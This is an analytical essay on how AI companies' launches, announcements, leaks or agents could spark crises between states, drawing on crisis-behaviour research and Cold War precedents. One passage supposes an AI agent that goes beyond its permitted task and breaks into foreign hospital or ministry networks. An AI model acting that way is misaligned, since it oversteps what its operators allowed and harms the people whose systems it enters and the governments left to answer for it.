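# Private AI firms as triggers of crises between states

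## What is an interstate crisis, and how could a company trigger one?

An interstate crisis occurs when a government sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and thinks fighting has become more likely. During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles, bombers and submarines that most alarmed their rivals, and decided where to send them. But companies, mostly in the United States and China, build and own frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable AI of its day. A company can release a system, boast about one, have one stolen or lose control of one without any minister or general making a decision. Could such an event start a crisis between two governments, and could they manage it?

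### What counts as a crisis

The definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project (ICB), which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded in 1975. According to the ICB's *Project Info* page, researchers then had little systematic knowledge of what triggered crises or how they ended, so the founders set out to record every military-security crisis since the end of the First World War.

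*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), the codebook for an earlier edition of the data, includes a case only if a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive three things: a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Elsewhere the codebook uses "heightened" instead of "high", which is more useful because it covers leaders who think war has become more likely but don't expect it.

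The definition depends entirely on perception, which the project's coders look for in diaries, memoirs and speeches. A government frightened by something harmless is therefore still in crisis. The codebook's scale of threats to "basic values" runs from economic harm, through loss of territory or influence, to threats to the population's survival. A foreign lead in AI would most easily count as a threat to influence, a category that includes declining power in the global system. Leaders who believed that the lead would soon leave them defenceless would rate the threat much higher.

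Most disputes between states do not meet the test for a crisis. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) studies the step just below it, where leaders see a threat and a deadline but do not yet think fighting has become more likely. An ordinary dispute has no such deadline. The paper identifies 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 that went no further than this step. In one, Bulgaria ordered its Turkish residents in 1950 to leave within three months, which left Turkey with a refugee problem and a deadline. Another was a 1964 tariff conflict between the United States and the European Common Market.

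A market shock can be sudden and very expensive without involving a rival state. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs drove a trillion-dollar fall in the American stock market within minutes, but the crash gave the American government no reason to expect an attack. Iakhnis and James treat wars as the subset of crises that escalate to extreme violence. Other crises involve no violence, and the codebook's example is the American alarm over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, in 1970.

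The International Crisis Behavior Project calls a crisis one-sided when one government perceives a crisis because of an adversary's words or acts, but the adversary does not. The project's *Version 16* data page cites a 1999 study that found 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, with behaviour significantly different from that in two-sided crises. A crisis that began with a company could easily be one-sided. For example, one government might hold emergency meetings about a product launch that officials in the other had noticed only in the business news.

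### Triggers, causes and the question of who acted

A trigger is the act, event or change that sets off a crisis, as distinct from its underlying cause. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, holds that conflicting interests between two or more states are at the foundation of any interstate crisis. At Cienfuegos, the trigger was intelligence reports, received by American leaders in September 1970, that the Soviet Union was building the base, and the underlying cause was the Soviet-American rivalry. Similar reports about a British base in the Caribbean would not have troubled Washington. Similarly, a powerful new Chinese AI model may alarm American officials where an equally powerful Canadian one would not.

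Brecher and Wilkenfeld sort triggers into nine kinds, ranging from verbal acts such as threats and demands to violence. One kind, "external change", includes intelligence reports and changes in a specific weapon or an offensive capability. A government can therefore go into crisis because it learns that a new weapon or capability exists, even if nobody has acted against it.

Researchers still tend to assume that a state triggers the crisis. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studies 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and divides the opening of each into three moves: a challenger commits the trigger act, a defender responds, and the challenger counter-responds. Each side treats the other's move as evidence of how strong, determined and trustworthy the other is. The paper notes some indication that these early stages are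 the most volatile, because neither side yet knows where the other's red lines are.

If a company makes the opening move, its home government enters only at the counter-response, answering for an act it did not choose. By then, the rival government may already have drawn conclusions about the home government's intentions. According to the study, challengers lower the risk of escalation if they open without violence and can show strength and resolve, but a government can use this finding only if it chooses the opening move.

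The project records who triggered each crisis. If a single state did, coders enter that state's number. They use 995 for a trigger from inside the country in crisis, 997 for an event involving several states, and 996 for a non-state actor. The codebook's examples of non-state actors are the United Nations, regional organisations, the oil exporters' group OPEC, the Palestine Liberation Organization and rebel forces. One such trigger, the UN General Assembly's vote in November 1947 to partition Palestine, put Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria into crisis at once.

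Companies have no code of their own. If an AI firm started a crisis, a coder would have to choose between the mixed category 996 and the number of the firm's home country, and that choice would amount to a judgement about responsibility. It helps that coders also record whom the alarmed government saw as the source of the threat. In the Guatemalan crisis of 1954, the triggering entity was Guatemala, but American leaders saw the threat as coming from international communism, with the Soviet Union behind it. Similarly, an AI firm could trigger a crisis while the alarmed government sees the firm's home government as the source of the threat.

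The project's current data cover 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors from 1918 to 2021, but its summary gives no total for code 996, so it doesn't show how many crises non-state actors have triggered. Counting the code in the files would produce a number, but that number would combine events as different as a UN vote and a guerrilla raid, and it would not show how many crises firms triggered. *Revisiting the democratic peace practice*, an article on 447 of the project's crises between 1918 and 2005, classes about half of them as involving non-state actors alongside states. That share can't replace the missing count, because a non-state actor can be involved in a crisis without triggering it. The project's separate dataset on non-state actors begins only with the crises of 1987. No total from these files could show how often AI firms start crises, because coverage stops in 2021, before the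 first mass-market chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond differently depending on who triggers a crisis. Andersen-Rodgers (2015), in *No table necessary?*, used the project's data to compare crises triggered by non-state actors with those triggered by other states, and found governments more prone to violent methods in the non-state cases. He had expected this because in such cases information is poorer, promises are harder to rely on, and leaders face stronger pressure from their own public not to back down. It is unclear how far this finding applies to companies. An AI firm has offices, bank accounts and a home state with courts, whereas a rebel army may have no address and no government able to restrain it. But information could still be poor and promises unreliable if the home government knows little about the firm's systems or cannot say what the firm will do next.

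Companies have rarely featured in this research. One of the 86 near crises on Iakhnis and James's list, the "Toshiba Propeller Incident" of 1986 to 1988, is named after a Japanese company, but the listed actors are the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. None of the twenty chapter titles in *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (University of Michigan Press, 2026), the newest survey of the field, mentions firms. Work on AI has also tended to give companies a minor role. In *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen looks for that crisis in autonomous weapons, nuclear systems and cyber weapons, and explicitly excludes the civil level. She does discuss private firms, as suppliers whose interests may differ from those of the state that buys from them.

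### What the companies make

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. Developers train the program on enormous quantities of text, images and practice problems, using an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time.

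Training such a model takes vast computing power, but the finished weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough suitable chips, without paying to train it again. A slower way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer without access to its weights trains another model on its outputs to pick up its abilities.

A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes actions on computer systems over many steps. Asked to find and fix a fault in a company's software, for example, it would read files, run programs, check the results and decide what to try next. An agent that can find security flaws to fix them can often find them to break in, so a rival state's defence ministry may take an interest in what the seller regards as an office product.

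The leading developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Chinese firms have published the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download, while the leading American firms mostly keep theirs secret and sell access over the internet. Foreigners can therefore see more of the Chinese models than of the American ones.

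### Four ways a firm could set off a crisis

A product launch is the most visible step a firm can take. The rival government's experts can then test the model by buying access through an intermediary, or by downloading the weights if the firm has published them. They cannot measure what the firm is still holding back, or what the home government's armed forces are doing with the same technology. The home government may have had weeks of warning if its own experts tested the model before release, or it may have learned of the launch at the same time as the public.

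Other states cannot test the claims in an announcement. Suppose an American firm says it has a model that can break into most of the world's computer systems, and that it will give access only to chosen partners. Officials in Beijing would have only the firm's statement and perhaps some selected test results. They would know that firms exaggerate to impress investors, but also that this one might be telling the truth, in which case American intelligence agencies could be among the partners. The codebook's category of verbal acts fits this case badly because its examples are threats, accusations and demands, while Beijing would have to treat the announcement more like an intelligence report of uncertain quality. The American government may know more than the public if the firm has briefed it, but it would still struggle to reassure Beijing, which would expect it to deny having access even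 if it had it.

A leak or theft can alarm either the firm's home government or a rival. Leaked documents about an unreleased model may persuade a rival government more than any announcement would, since the firm did not mean to publish them. If the rival's spies steal the model's weights, the home government sees a threat and may feel pressed to act before the rival can use the model. If criminals or a third country steal them, both governments may face a capability that neither controls. Theft is likely to give governments the least warning of any trigger. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the firm may not notice for some time, and the home government generally depends on the firm to report the loss.

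A company could also trigger a crisis through an AI agent that acts without authority. A firm sets the agent a task, perhaps in a test, and it goes beyond what anyone permitted and enters computers in another country. The defenders there see an intruder in a hospital or ministry network, with traffic that leads back to data centres in a rival state. Attribution, the work of identifying who carried out an intrusion, is slow even in ordinary cases. Here, investigators could trace the machines correctly and still not know whether anyone ordered the intrusion. The firm's home government may first hear of it from the victim, and if it truthfully says it knew nothing, a guilty government would have given the same answer.

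Each of these events becomes a crisis only if a state's leaders see a threat, believe they have limited time to respond, and come to think that fighting is more likely. Most launches and leaks will fall far short of that. If one did become a crisis, the two governments would have to negotiate. The firm that triggered it would not take part in the talks, and it would have no duty under any agreement unless its home government imposed one through domestic law or persuaded the firm to accept it. The rival government would therefore have to judge both whether the other government meant its promises and whether it could make the firm keep them. Meanwhile, the firm might have another release scheduled, and its agents might still be running.

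## Were the triggers of Cold War crises really all in state hands?

During the Cold War, governments held almost all strategic capabilities, but private people and firms still caused some alarms. Cuban exiles fired on Soviet ships, a South Korean airliner strayed over Soviet military bases, and a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside the Kremlin. Their own governments had ordered none of this. Unlike these people and firms, an AI firm might own something that could change the balance of power.

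### How governments kept the bomb to themselves

Companies and universities did much of the work of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. After the war, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* placed nearly all of that work under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and compensated the previous owners. It also became the only lawful owner of plants that made such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

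The commission could make weapons only with the President's "express consent and direction", which he had to renew at least once a year. He also decided when to hand weapons to the armed forces. Anyone else who made or acquired a weapon without authority broke the law.

Contractors still ran much of the system. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. But firms produced fissionable material in government-owned plants, under contracts that had to provide for frequent inspections and forbid subcontracting without permission. The FBI investigated contractors' employees before they could see secret data. A contractor who made a breakthrough could not announce it, because the Act restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons. Disclosing such data with intent to injure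 the United States could bring life imprisonment or death.

Congress later loosened the rules on ownership. Its *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to build and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel and no licensee could receive it on terms that would permit building a weapon. Ten years later, Johnson (1964) announced in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* that companies could own the fuel too. The new law, Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), preserved the government's power to regulate the material, and power companies still had no say in whether the United States tested or deployed a bomb.

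The Soviet Union had no private contractors to restrain. From 1953, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the country's uranium mines, reactors, weapons laboratories and closed cities. The state also controlled what was announced about its work. When Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949, Moscow said nothing, and President Truman announced the test after American aircraft detected the fallout. The state also launched Sputnik, the satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

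Leaders did not choose every trigger, even when it was in state hands. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. The same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East by mistake, and Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Still, the officers and pilots belonged to a chain of command. The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents were both based on the assumption that a government that had to explain an incident could also give orders to the people who had caused it.

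### Exiles with a machine gun

The Cuban exiles who wanted to overthrow Fidel Castro were under no such chain of command. On the night of 17 March 1963, less than five months after the missile crisis, a group of them approached the Cuban port of Isabela de Sagua in a small boat and fired a heavy machine gun at the *L'gov*, a Soviet cargo ship. They may not have set out to hit a Soviet ship. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, explained that such raiders usually shot at "whatever is the biggest object within reach" (*Memorandum from McGeorge Bundy to the President, April 3*). Two days after the raid, the groups responsible, Alpha 66 and the Second Front of the Escambray, announced it at a press conference in a Washington hotel. On 26 March another exile group, accompanied by a freelance photojournalist, attacked a second Soviet ship, the *Baku*, as it loaded sugar in the port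 of Caibarién.

Moscow blamed the American government. In a protest note that the American ambassador forwarded to Washington (Kohler (1963), in *Telegram 2422 from Moscow, March 27*), the Soviet government argued that the exiles sheltered on American territory and could not have acted without American weapons, ships and money, so Washington "bears full responsibility". According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also told Kohler in person that the groups acted only with the "knowledge and connivance" of the American government. Kohler replied that the men who attacked the *L'gov* had not come from the United States and had no connection with its government. Gromyko asked whether Washington really expected anyone to believe that it could do nothing about them.

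Gromyko had good reason to be sceptical, because it was hard to tell private exiles from American agents. The CIA still had a commando unit of 35 exiles and 26 agents in Cuba in April 1961, the day after Castro's troops rounded up the last of the exile brigade that the agency had landed at the Bay of Pigs, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. Later in 1963, American officials discussed paying exile groups that they called "autonomous" and concealing American involvement (the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*). A government that knew about earlier operations had little reason to believe an American denial, even a true one, though this evidence does not show that Washington ordered the March raids.

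Washington also knew little about the raiders. Chase (1963), in *Memorandum From Gordon Chase of the National Security Council Staff*, told Bundy that the first raid had exposed a "jurisdictional problem" over whether the CIA or the FBI should be watching these groups. By 27 March, each agency thought the job belonged mainly to the other, according to *Memorandum from Gordon Chase to McGeorge Bundy, March 27*. Another memorandum from Chase to Bundy that day reported that the CIA did not know where the second group of raiders had its secret base and assumed it was on one of the Keys, the low islands off Florida and in the Bahamas. It also said that Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not want the exiles "running our policy".

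The raids could have led to something worse. The first Soviet protest arrived ten days after the attack, and Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, took its mild tone as a sign that Moscow would accept some humiliation to avoid reopening the missile crisis. But in his *Intelligence Note from Hilsman to Rusk, March 27*, he wrote that he thought the Soviets would feel compelled to answer the second attack more firmly. He expected them to seek a public American promise not to support such raids, perhaps through the United Nations. He doubted that they would fire on American reconnaissance planes or harass American shipping, but did not rule it out.

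The administration moved quickly against the raiders. Measures proposed on 28 March included more searches for boats, warnings to suspects, and closing down the raiders' radio transmitters (Chase, *Memorandum from Gordon Chase to McGeorge Bundy, March 28*). Over the next two days, officials meeting in Miami learned that exiles were planning ten more raids. The White House sent a Coast Guard aircraft to watch an island in the Bahamas where a raid seemed about to start, and the officials sought help from Britain, which ruled the Bahamas (State Department, *Actions and Recommendations to Prevent Pin-Prick Raids against Cuba*). On 30 March the State and Justice Departments promised to take "every step necessary" to stop the raids. The New York Times reported that immigration officers had restricted the movements of some exiles, who could be arrested or deported if they disobeyed. The restrictions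 applied to fewer than thirty people (Chase, *Exile Groups*, 1963), but they angered many exiles, and the head of the main exile council resigned in protest that April.

Moscow then sent its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a message for Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother. The State Department's *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador* repeated that Washington could not escape responsibility, and noted that nobody had fired on Soviet ships even in the worst moments of the missile crisis. But it also said that the new American measures would "deserve a positive evaluation" if they really were meant to end the raids. The Soviet government therefore judged Washington more by whether it could stop further raids than by its claims of innocence.

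### Two aircraft

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Alaska, and killed all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, concluded ten years later that the crew had probably failed to notice that the autopilot was holding a fixed heading instead of following the planned route. The airliner flew over the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin, where the Soviet Union had important bases.

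An American reconnaissance plane had been flying near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet air defence officers took the airliner for another one. The Soviet government first avoided admitting the shooting, then said that the airliner had been spying for the United States. Moscow thus presented a private South Korean company's navigational mistake as an American provocation. South Korea had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union and could do little but demand an apology and compensation, so Washington led the response. President Reagan called the shooting a massacre. By then the main grievance had shifted from the airline's mistake to the Soviet armed forces' response to it.

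Governments later reduced the risk that a similar mistake would kill people. In 1984 the member states of the aviation agency agreed on an amendment to its founding convention stating that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific so that controllers could warn one another about a stray airliner. This did not require anyone to settle whether Flight 007 had been spying.

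On 28 May 1987, 18-year-old Mathias Rust deliberately flew a rented Cessna from Helsinki into Soviet airspace and landed on a bridge beside Red Square in Moscow. He said he hoped to bring East and West closer together. Soviet radar had detected him and a fighter pilot had seen his plane, but commanders had become wary of firing on civilian aircraft after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and some controllers later mistook the Cessna for a Soviet plane.

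The Soviet leadership did not treat the flight as a West German attack. Mikhail Gorbachev used it to dismiss his defence minister and the head of the air defence forces, which also weakened military opponents of his reforms. A Soviet court sentenced Rust to four years in a labour camp, but the authorities released him after about fourteen months in custody. West Germany treated the flight as a private citizen's offence and asked for leniency.

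The two flights differed in many ways. A slow Cessna in daylight looks less like a spy plane than a jet at night, but the political setting mattered too. In 1983 Soviet leaders feared that Reagan might be preparing for war. By 1987 the two sides were close to a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, and Gorbachev had good reason to treat Rust only as an embarrassment to his generals.

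### A steamer on the Niagara River

Private actors could trigger crises between states long before the Cold War. In December 1837, after a failed rebellion in the British colony of Upper Canada, rebels occupied Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. American sympathisers joined them, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, carried men and supplies to the island. British officials considered the ship part of an armed attack that the American authorities had failed to stop. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed the river, seized the *Caroline* at its mooring in New York State, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. One American, Amos Durfee, was killed.

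President Martin Van Buren protested to Britain but also sent General Winfield Scott to calm the border. He had few legal powers to stop the volunteers. An 1818 law let courts punish Americans who launched military expeditions against friendly countries, but gave officials little power to stop them beforehand. About ten weeks after the raid, Congress passed the neutrality law of 1838. For two years it let officials seize boats, vehicles and weapons if they had good reason to think someone was about to use them in such an expedition.

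The law did not stop the attacks. In May 1838 a band of raiders burned a British steamer, and in November a few hundred men crossed the St Lawrence River and fought British troops for several days. In 1840 New York State arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for Durfee's murder. Britain said that the raid in which Durfee was killed had been an official act, for which no individual should stand trial, and warned that executing McLeod would mean war. The American government replied that it could not make New York drop the case. A jury acquitted McLeod in 1841. The following year Congress let federal judges free foreigners in such cases, to prevent another state prosecution from risking war.

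Lawyers remember the affair for the test that Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, set for using force in self-defence. He wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same affair, a government was held responsible for citizens it barely controlled. Britain used force inside the United States because it did not trust Washington to restrain its citizens, and Washington responded by giving itself more power over them.

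### Why states stopped tolerating private violence

Janice Thomson, a political scientist, argued in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) that governments gained their monopoly over violence abroad partly because of cases like this one. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, European rulers had encouraged private force. They licensed privateers (private ships that could capture enemy vessels in wartime), hired foreign soldiers, and chartered trading companies with their own armies, such as the English and Dutch East India Companies. This was cheap, and it let rulers share in the gains from successful ventures and deny responsibility for failed ones.

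But private fighters had their own interests. Privateers often turned to piracy when a war ended, and companies attacked the subjects of states with which their home governments were at peace. In 1622, for example, the English East India Company helped Persia take Hormuz from the Portuguese, then ruled by the Spanish king, although England and Spain were not at war. Citizens who enlisted under a foreign flag could draw a neutral country into a conflict. As other governments grew less willing to accept that such people acted alone, rulers could no longer credibly deny responsibility and needed to control what left their territory.

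Thomson argues that this pressure from other states helped turn private violence from a useful tool into a liability. The United States passed its first neutrality law in 1794, after a French envoy had commissioned privateers in American ports to attack British ships. In 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering.

Other scholars explain the change differently. Deborah Avant stressed military defeat and domestic politics to explain why states replaced mercenaries with citizen armies, and Sarah Percy has argued that moral disapproval of mercenaries mattered in its own right. Their accounts can fit with Thomson's, since she was explaining the decline of several kinds of private violence and they were concerned mainly with mercenaries. The cases of 1838 and 1963 support the part of her argument most relevant here, because in both the home government tightened its control after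 a foreign government held it responsible for private raiders.

### What is different about an AI firm

The exiles of 1963 had small boats and a machine gun. They were dangerous because Cuba and the United States were backed by nuclear forces, which the exiles did not control. The same was true of the airline and of Rust. An AI firm, by contrast, may own the capability that a rival government fears. The closest Cold War equivalent would be a General Electric that owned the plutonium it made at Hanford, tested a bomb whenever its engineers were ready, and reported the results to investors.

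The Cold War analogy has limits because an AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, is not inherently a weapon. The same model can write invoices or look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and its military value depends on who uses it and how well they can fit it into their operations. A rival government may therefore struggle to say exactly what it fears, and the home government may struggle to show that the fear is mistaken.

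The exiles and AI firms also differ in intent. The exiles raided only to provoke, while an AI firm launches products and announces results because its business depends on them. Kennedy lost some support in Miami by restraining fewer than thirty exiles, but he gave up nothing that the American economy or armed forces needed. A government that delayed every powerful AI model until its rivals felt safe would hold back an industry that it hopes will make the country richer and stronger.

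American policy has so far favoured the industry. The historian Niall Ferguson describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and the other between the United States and China (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He notes that an executive order of June 2026 asks, but does not require, some firms to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. Under the 1946 Act, by contrast, no one could make an atomic weapon without the President's consent. In Thomson's terms, private power may still bring governments more benefit than trouble. That could change if a rival government began to hold them responsible for what their firms do, as Moscow did in 1963.

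## How could a launch, an announcement or a leak lead a rival government to act?

A rival government that hears of a new AI capability has to estimate what the model can do, find out who controls it and judge how quickly it will change the balance of power. It can then wait, build something similar, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or use force. Early mistakes affect the later steps. If officials overestimate what a model can do, for example, they will also expect the balance to shift sooner, and waiting will look more dangerous than it is.

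### Estimating what a model can do

During the Cold War, analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs. An AI model is harder to assess, partly because its abilities depend on how much computing power the user has. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain that newer models can reason for longer before they answer, which may let them complete tasks they would fail with less reasoning. Suppose Chinese experts buy ordinary access to an American model and find that it cannot break into a well-defended network. They still would not know whether an American intelligence agency could succeed by running the same model for longer on far more chips.

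A rival government would also have to guess whether American forces could make use of the model. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well militaries absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb it to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A foreign government can read about a new model in the newspapers, but it would need good spies to learn how well the other side's officers are using it.

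Even officials in the firms' own country, who can call the companies and ask, struggle to judge what AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general interviewed for the same paper, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

Some scholars think this uncertainty is more dangerous than the technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before such systems arrive, when states may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She therefore suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in his own paper that speed is dangerous because it pushes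 companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, a launch that foreign experts can test may calm a rival by replacing rumours with evidence. But by Brundage's reasoning, a firm hurrying to launch would also be more likely to cause an accident.

Foreign governments have reasons to take a company's alarming announcement seriously, even though their officials know that companies exaggerate and would often be right to dismiss it as marketing. Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials regard suspicion as their job, and many feel that it is safer to assume the worst. Jervis added that this bias is not necessarily foolish, because leaders may fear a needless arms race less than the consequences of trusting an enemy.

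He was writing about hostile intentions, but similar reasoning applies to claims of technical progress. An intelligence officer wastes some time and money by taking a false boast seriously, but may leave the country exposed by ignoring a true warning.

Some announcements are also harder to dismiss than others. Political scientists call an act a costly signal if it is believable because the actor gives something up by doing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis, which shows that it will accept sacrifices to get its way. A firm that calls its model dangerous and then refuses to sell it gives up revenue, so its claim is more believable than an advertisement. The refusal still doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the firm might be short of chips or want the publicity.

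### Who is in charge?

Once officials believe that a capability exists, they need to know who decides how to use it. Jervis argued that governments tend to see others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know from experience that their own policies come out of bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions. With a foreign government, they mostly see the final decision, so they look for a plan that would explain it.

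Jervis's example is a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments wanted a settlement, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. Jervis also cites research on the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

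An AI firm's launch could cause the same confusion. Suppose an American firm releases a powerful model in the same month that the Pentagon signs a contract with it and the President gives a speech about winning the AI race. Officials in Beijing might see a coordinated campaign, even if the firm chose the date because a competitor was about to launch and the President's speechwriter didn't know about the model.

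If Chinese officials wrongly believed that the US government was behind a firm's action, American officials might not think to correct them. Jervis suggested that people who aren't hiding their intentions usually assume that others see those intentions accurately. If everyone in Washington knows that the firm acted alone, they may assume that Beijing knows it too, and so send no explanation.

Jervis offered these claims as hypotheses and supported them with historical examples and some psychological experiments. This evidence shows that such mistakes happen, but not how often. A doctoral thesis provides more systematic evidence on an AI firm. It examines the reaction to AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

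Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that DeepMind's AlphaGo led to a significant increase in publications on military AI by the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Xiao estimated this effect using synthetic control, a method that combines comparison cases that had followed a similar path before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. A qualitative study in the thesis found that the Chinese military treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI.

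Patell and Guest quote Xiao's conclusion that Chinese military researchers saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". They use it to answer the objection that a rival has little to fear from the American government if companies build the most powerful AI. They point out that the government could buy what the companies make. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the links between government and companies were weak, rivals might believe they were strong.

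The AlphaGo case supports this point well, because a board-game program from a London laboratory had little obvious connection to American military power. It is also evidence that military analysts pay attention to some of what companies do, although AlphaGo was more credible than a press release because anyone could watch it play. But the thesis relies on journal articles rather than government decisions, so it shows that researchers became more interested in military AI, not that Chinese leaders feared an attack or thought they had little time to respond.

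American analysts often read Chinese firms in a similar way. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, identifies at least seven Chinese developers with powerful AI systems. It argues that the Communist Party treats such systems as tools for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. On this view, the party has erased the boundaries between state, army and private business. That may be closer to the truth in China than in the United States, but an analyst who assumes it will have trouble recognising when a Chinese firm launches a system for purely commercial reasons.

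### When the news leaks

A firm that launches or announces a model chooses the date, the wording and the test results it publishes. It can also brief its home government beforehand, or postpone the event if a military confrontation has just begun. If the news leaks, neither the firm nor its government controls these things. News of a powerful model could reach a rival during a dispute over Taiwan, and officials in Washington might have to answer questions about a document they had never seen.

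Leaked documents are also easy to misread because employees write them for colleagues. An engineer's memo might describe the worst thing a model could conceivably do. Everyone in the company might know that this was very unlikely, but a foreign intelligence service reading the memo would not. Jervis describes a similar failure inside a single army. In November 1941, ten days before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor, Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that.

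The consequences depend on what has leaked. A document can convince a rival government that it is falling behind without helping it catch up. Leaked model weights do help it catch up, so a rival that gets a copy has less reason to fear the firm's home government. If the weights appear on the open internet, the two governments can no longer agree to restrict access to the model, because neither can recall the copies.

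### Waiting, matching and sanctions

A government may feel less able to wait for better information if it expects the balance of power to change quickly rather than slowly. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made about as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Nuclear-armed states rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack, so a breakthrough in finding them could weaken a deterrent that a country had spent decades building.

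This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but a Chinese or Russian planner could reasonably worry that a leading American AI company is considering it.

After AlphaGo beat a Go champion, China mainly tried to catch up. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the victory was a "Sputnik moment" for China, where most people had believed that no machine could beat a champion. As late as 2015, the big American technology companies had not seen Chinese firms as serious rivals in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. Matching a rival in this way is expensive and can feed an arms race, but it is slow and gives neither side an immediate reason to expect an attack.

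Elsewhere in the thesis, Xiao uses a mathematical model to argue that governments often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, not when it is greatest. This would explain why the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China as China came closer to making its own, and why Russia cut energy exports as Europe was finding other suppliers. Xiao also tried to explain why China had not yet used its dominance in manufacturing in the same way. That example became outdated in April 2025, a month after Columbia University published the thesis, when China restricted exports of several rare earth metals that foreign manufacturers depend on.

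If the argument is right, a company's success could bring on sanctions. For example, if a Chinese firm announced that it had trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips, American officials might conclude that export controls would hurt for only another year or two.

### Why a weakening state might attack first

The same fear of losing leverage can lead to war, even though war destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by agreeing on a settlement that reflected their strength. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight despite these losses for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI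 and argues that the difficulty of making binding commitments is especially dangerous when one state seems close to building AI far more capable than people.

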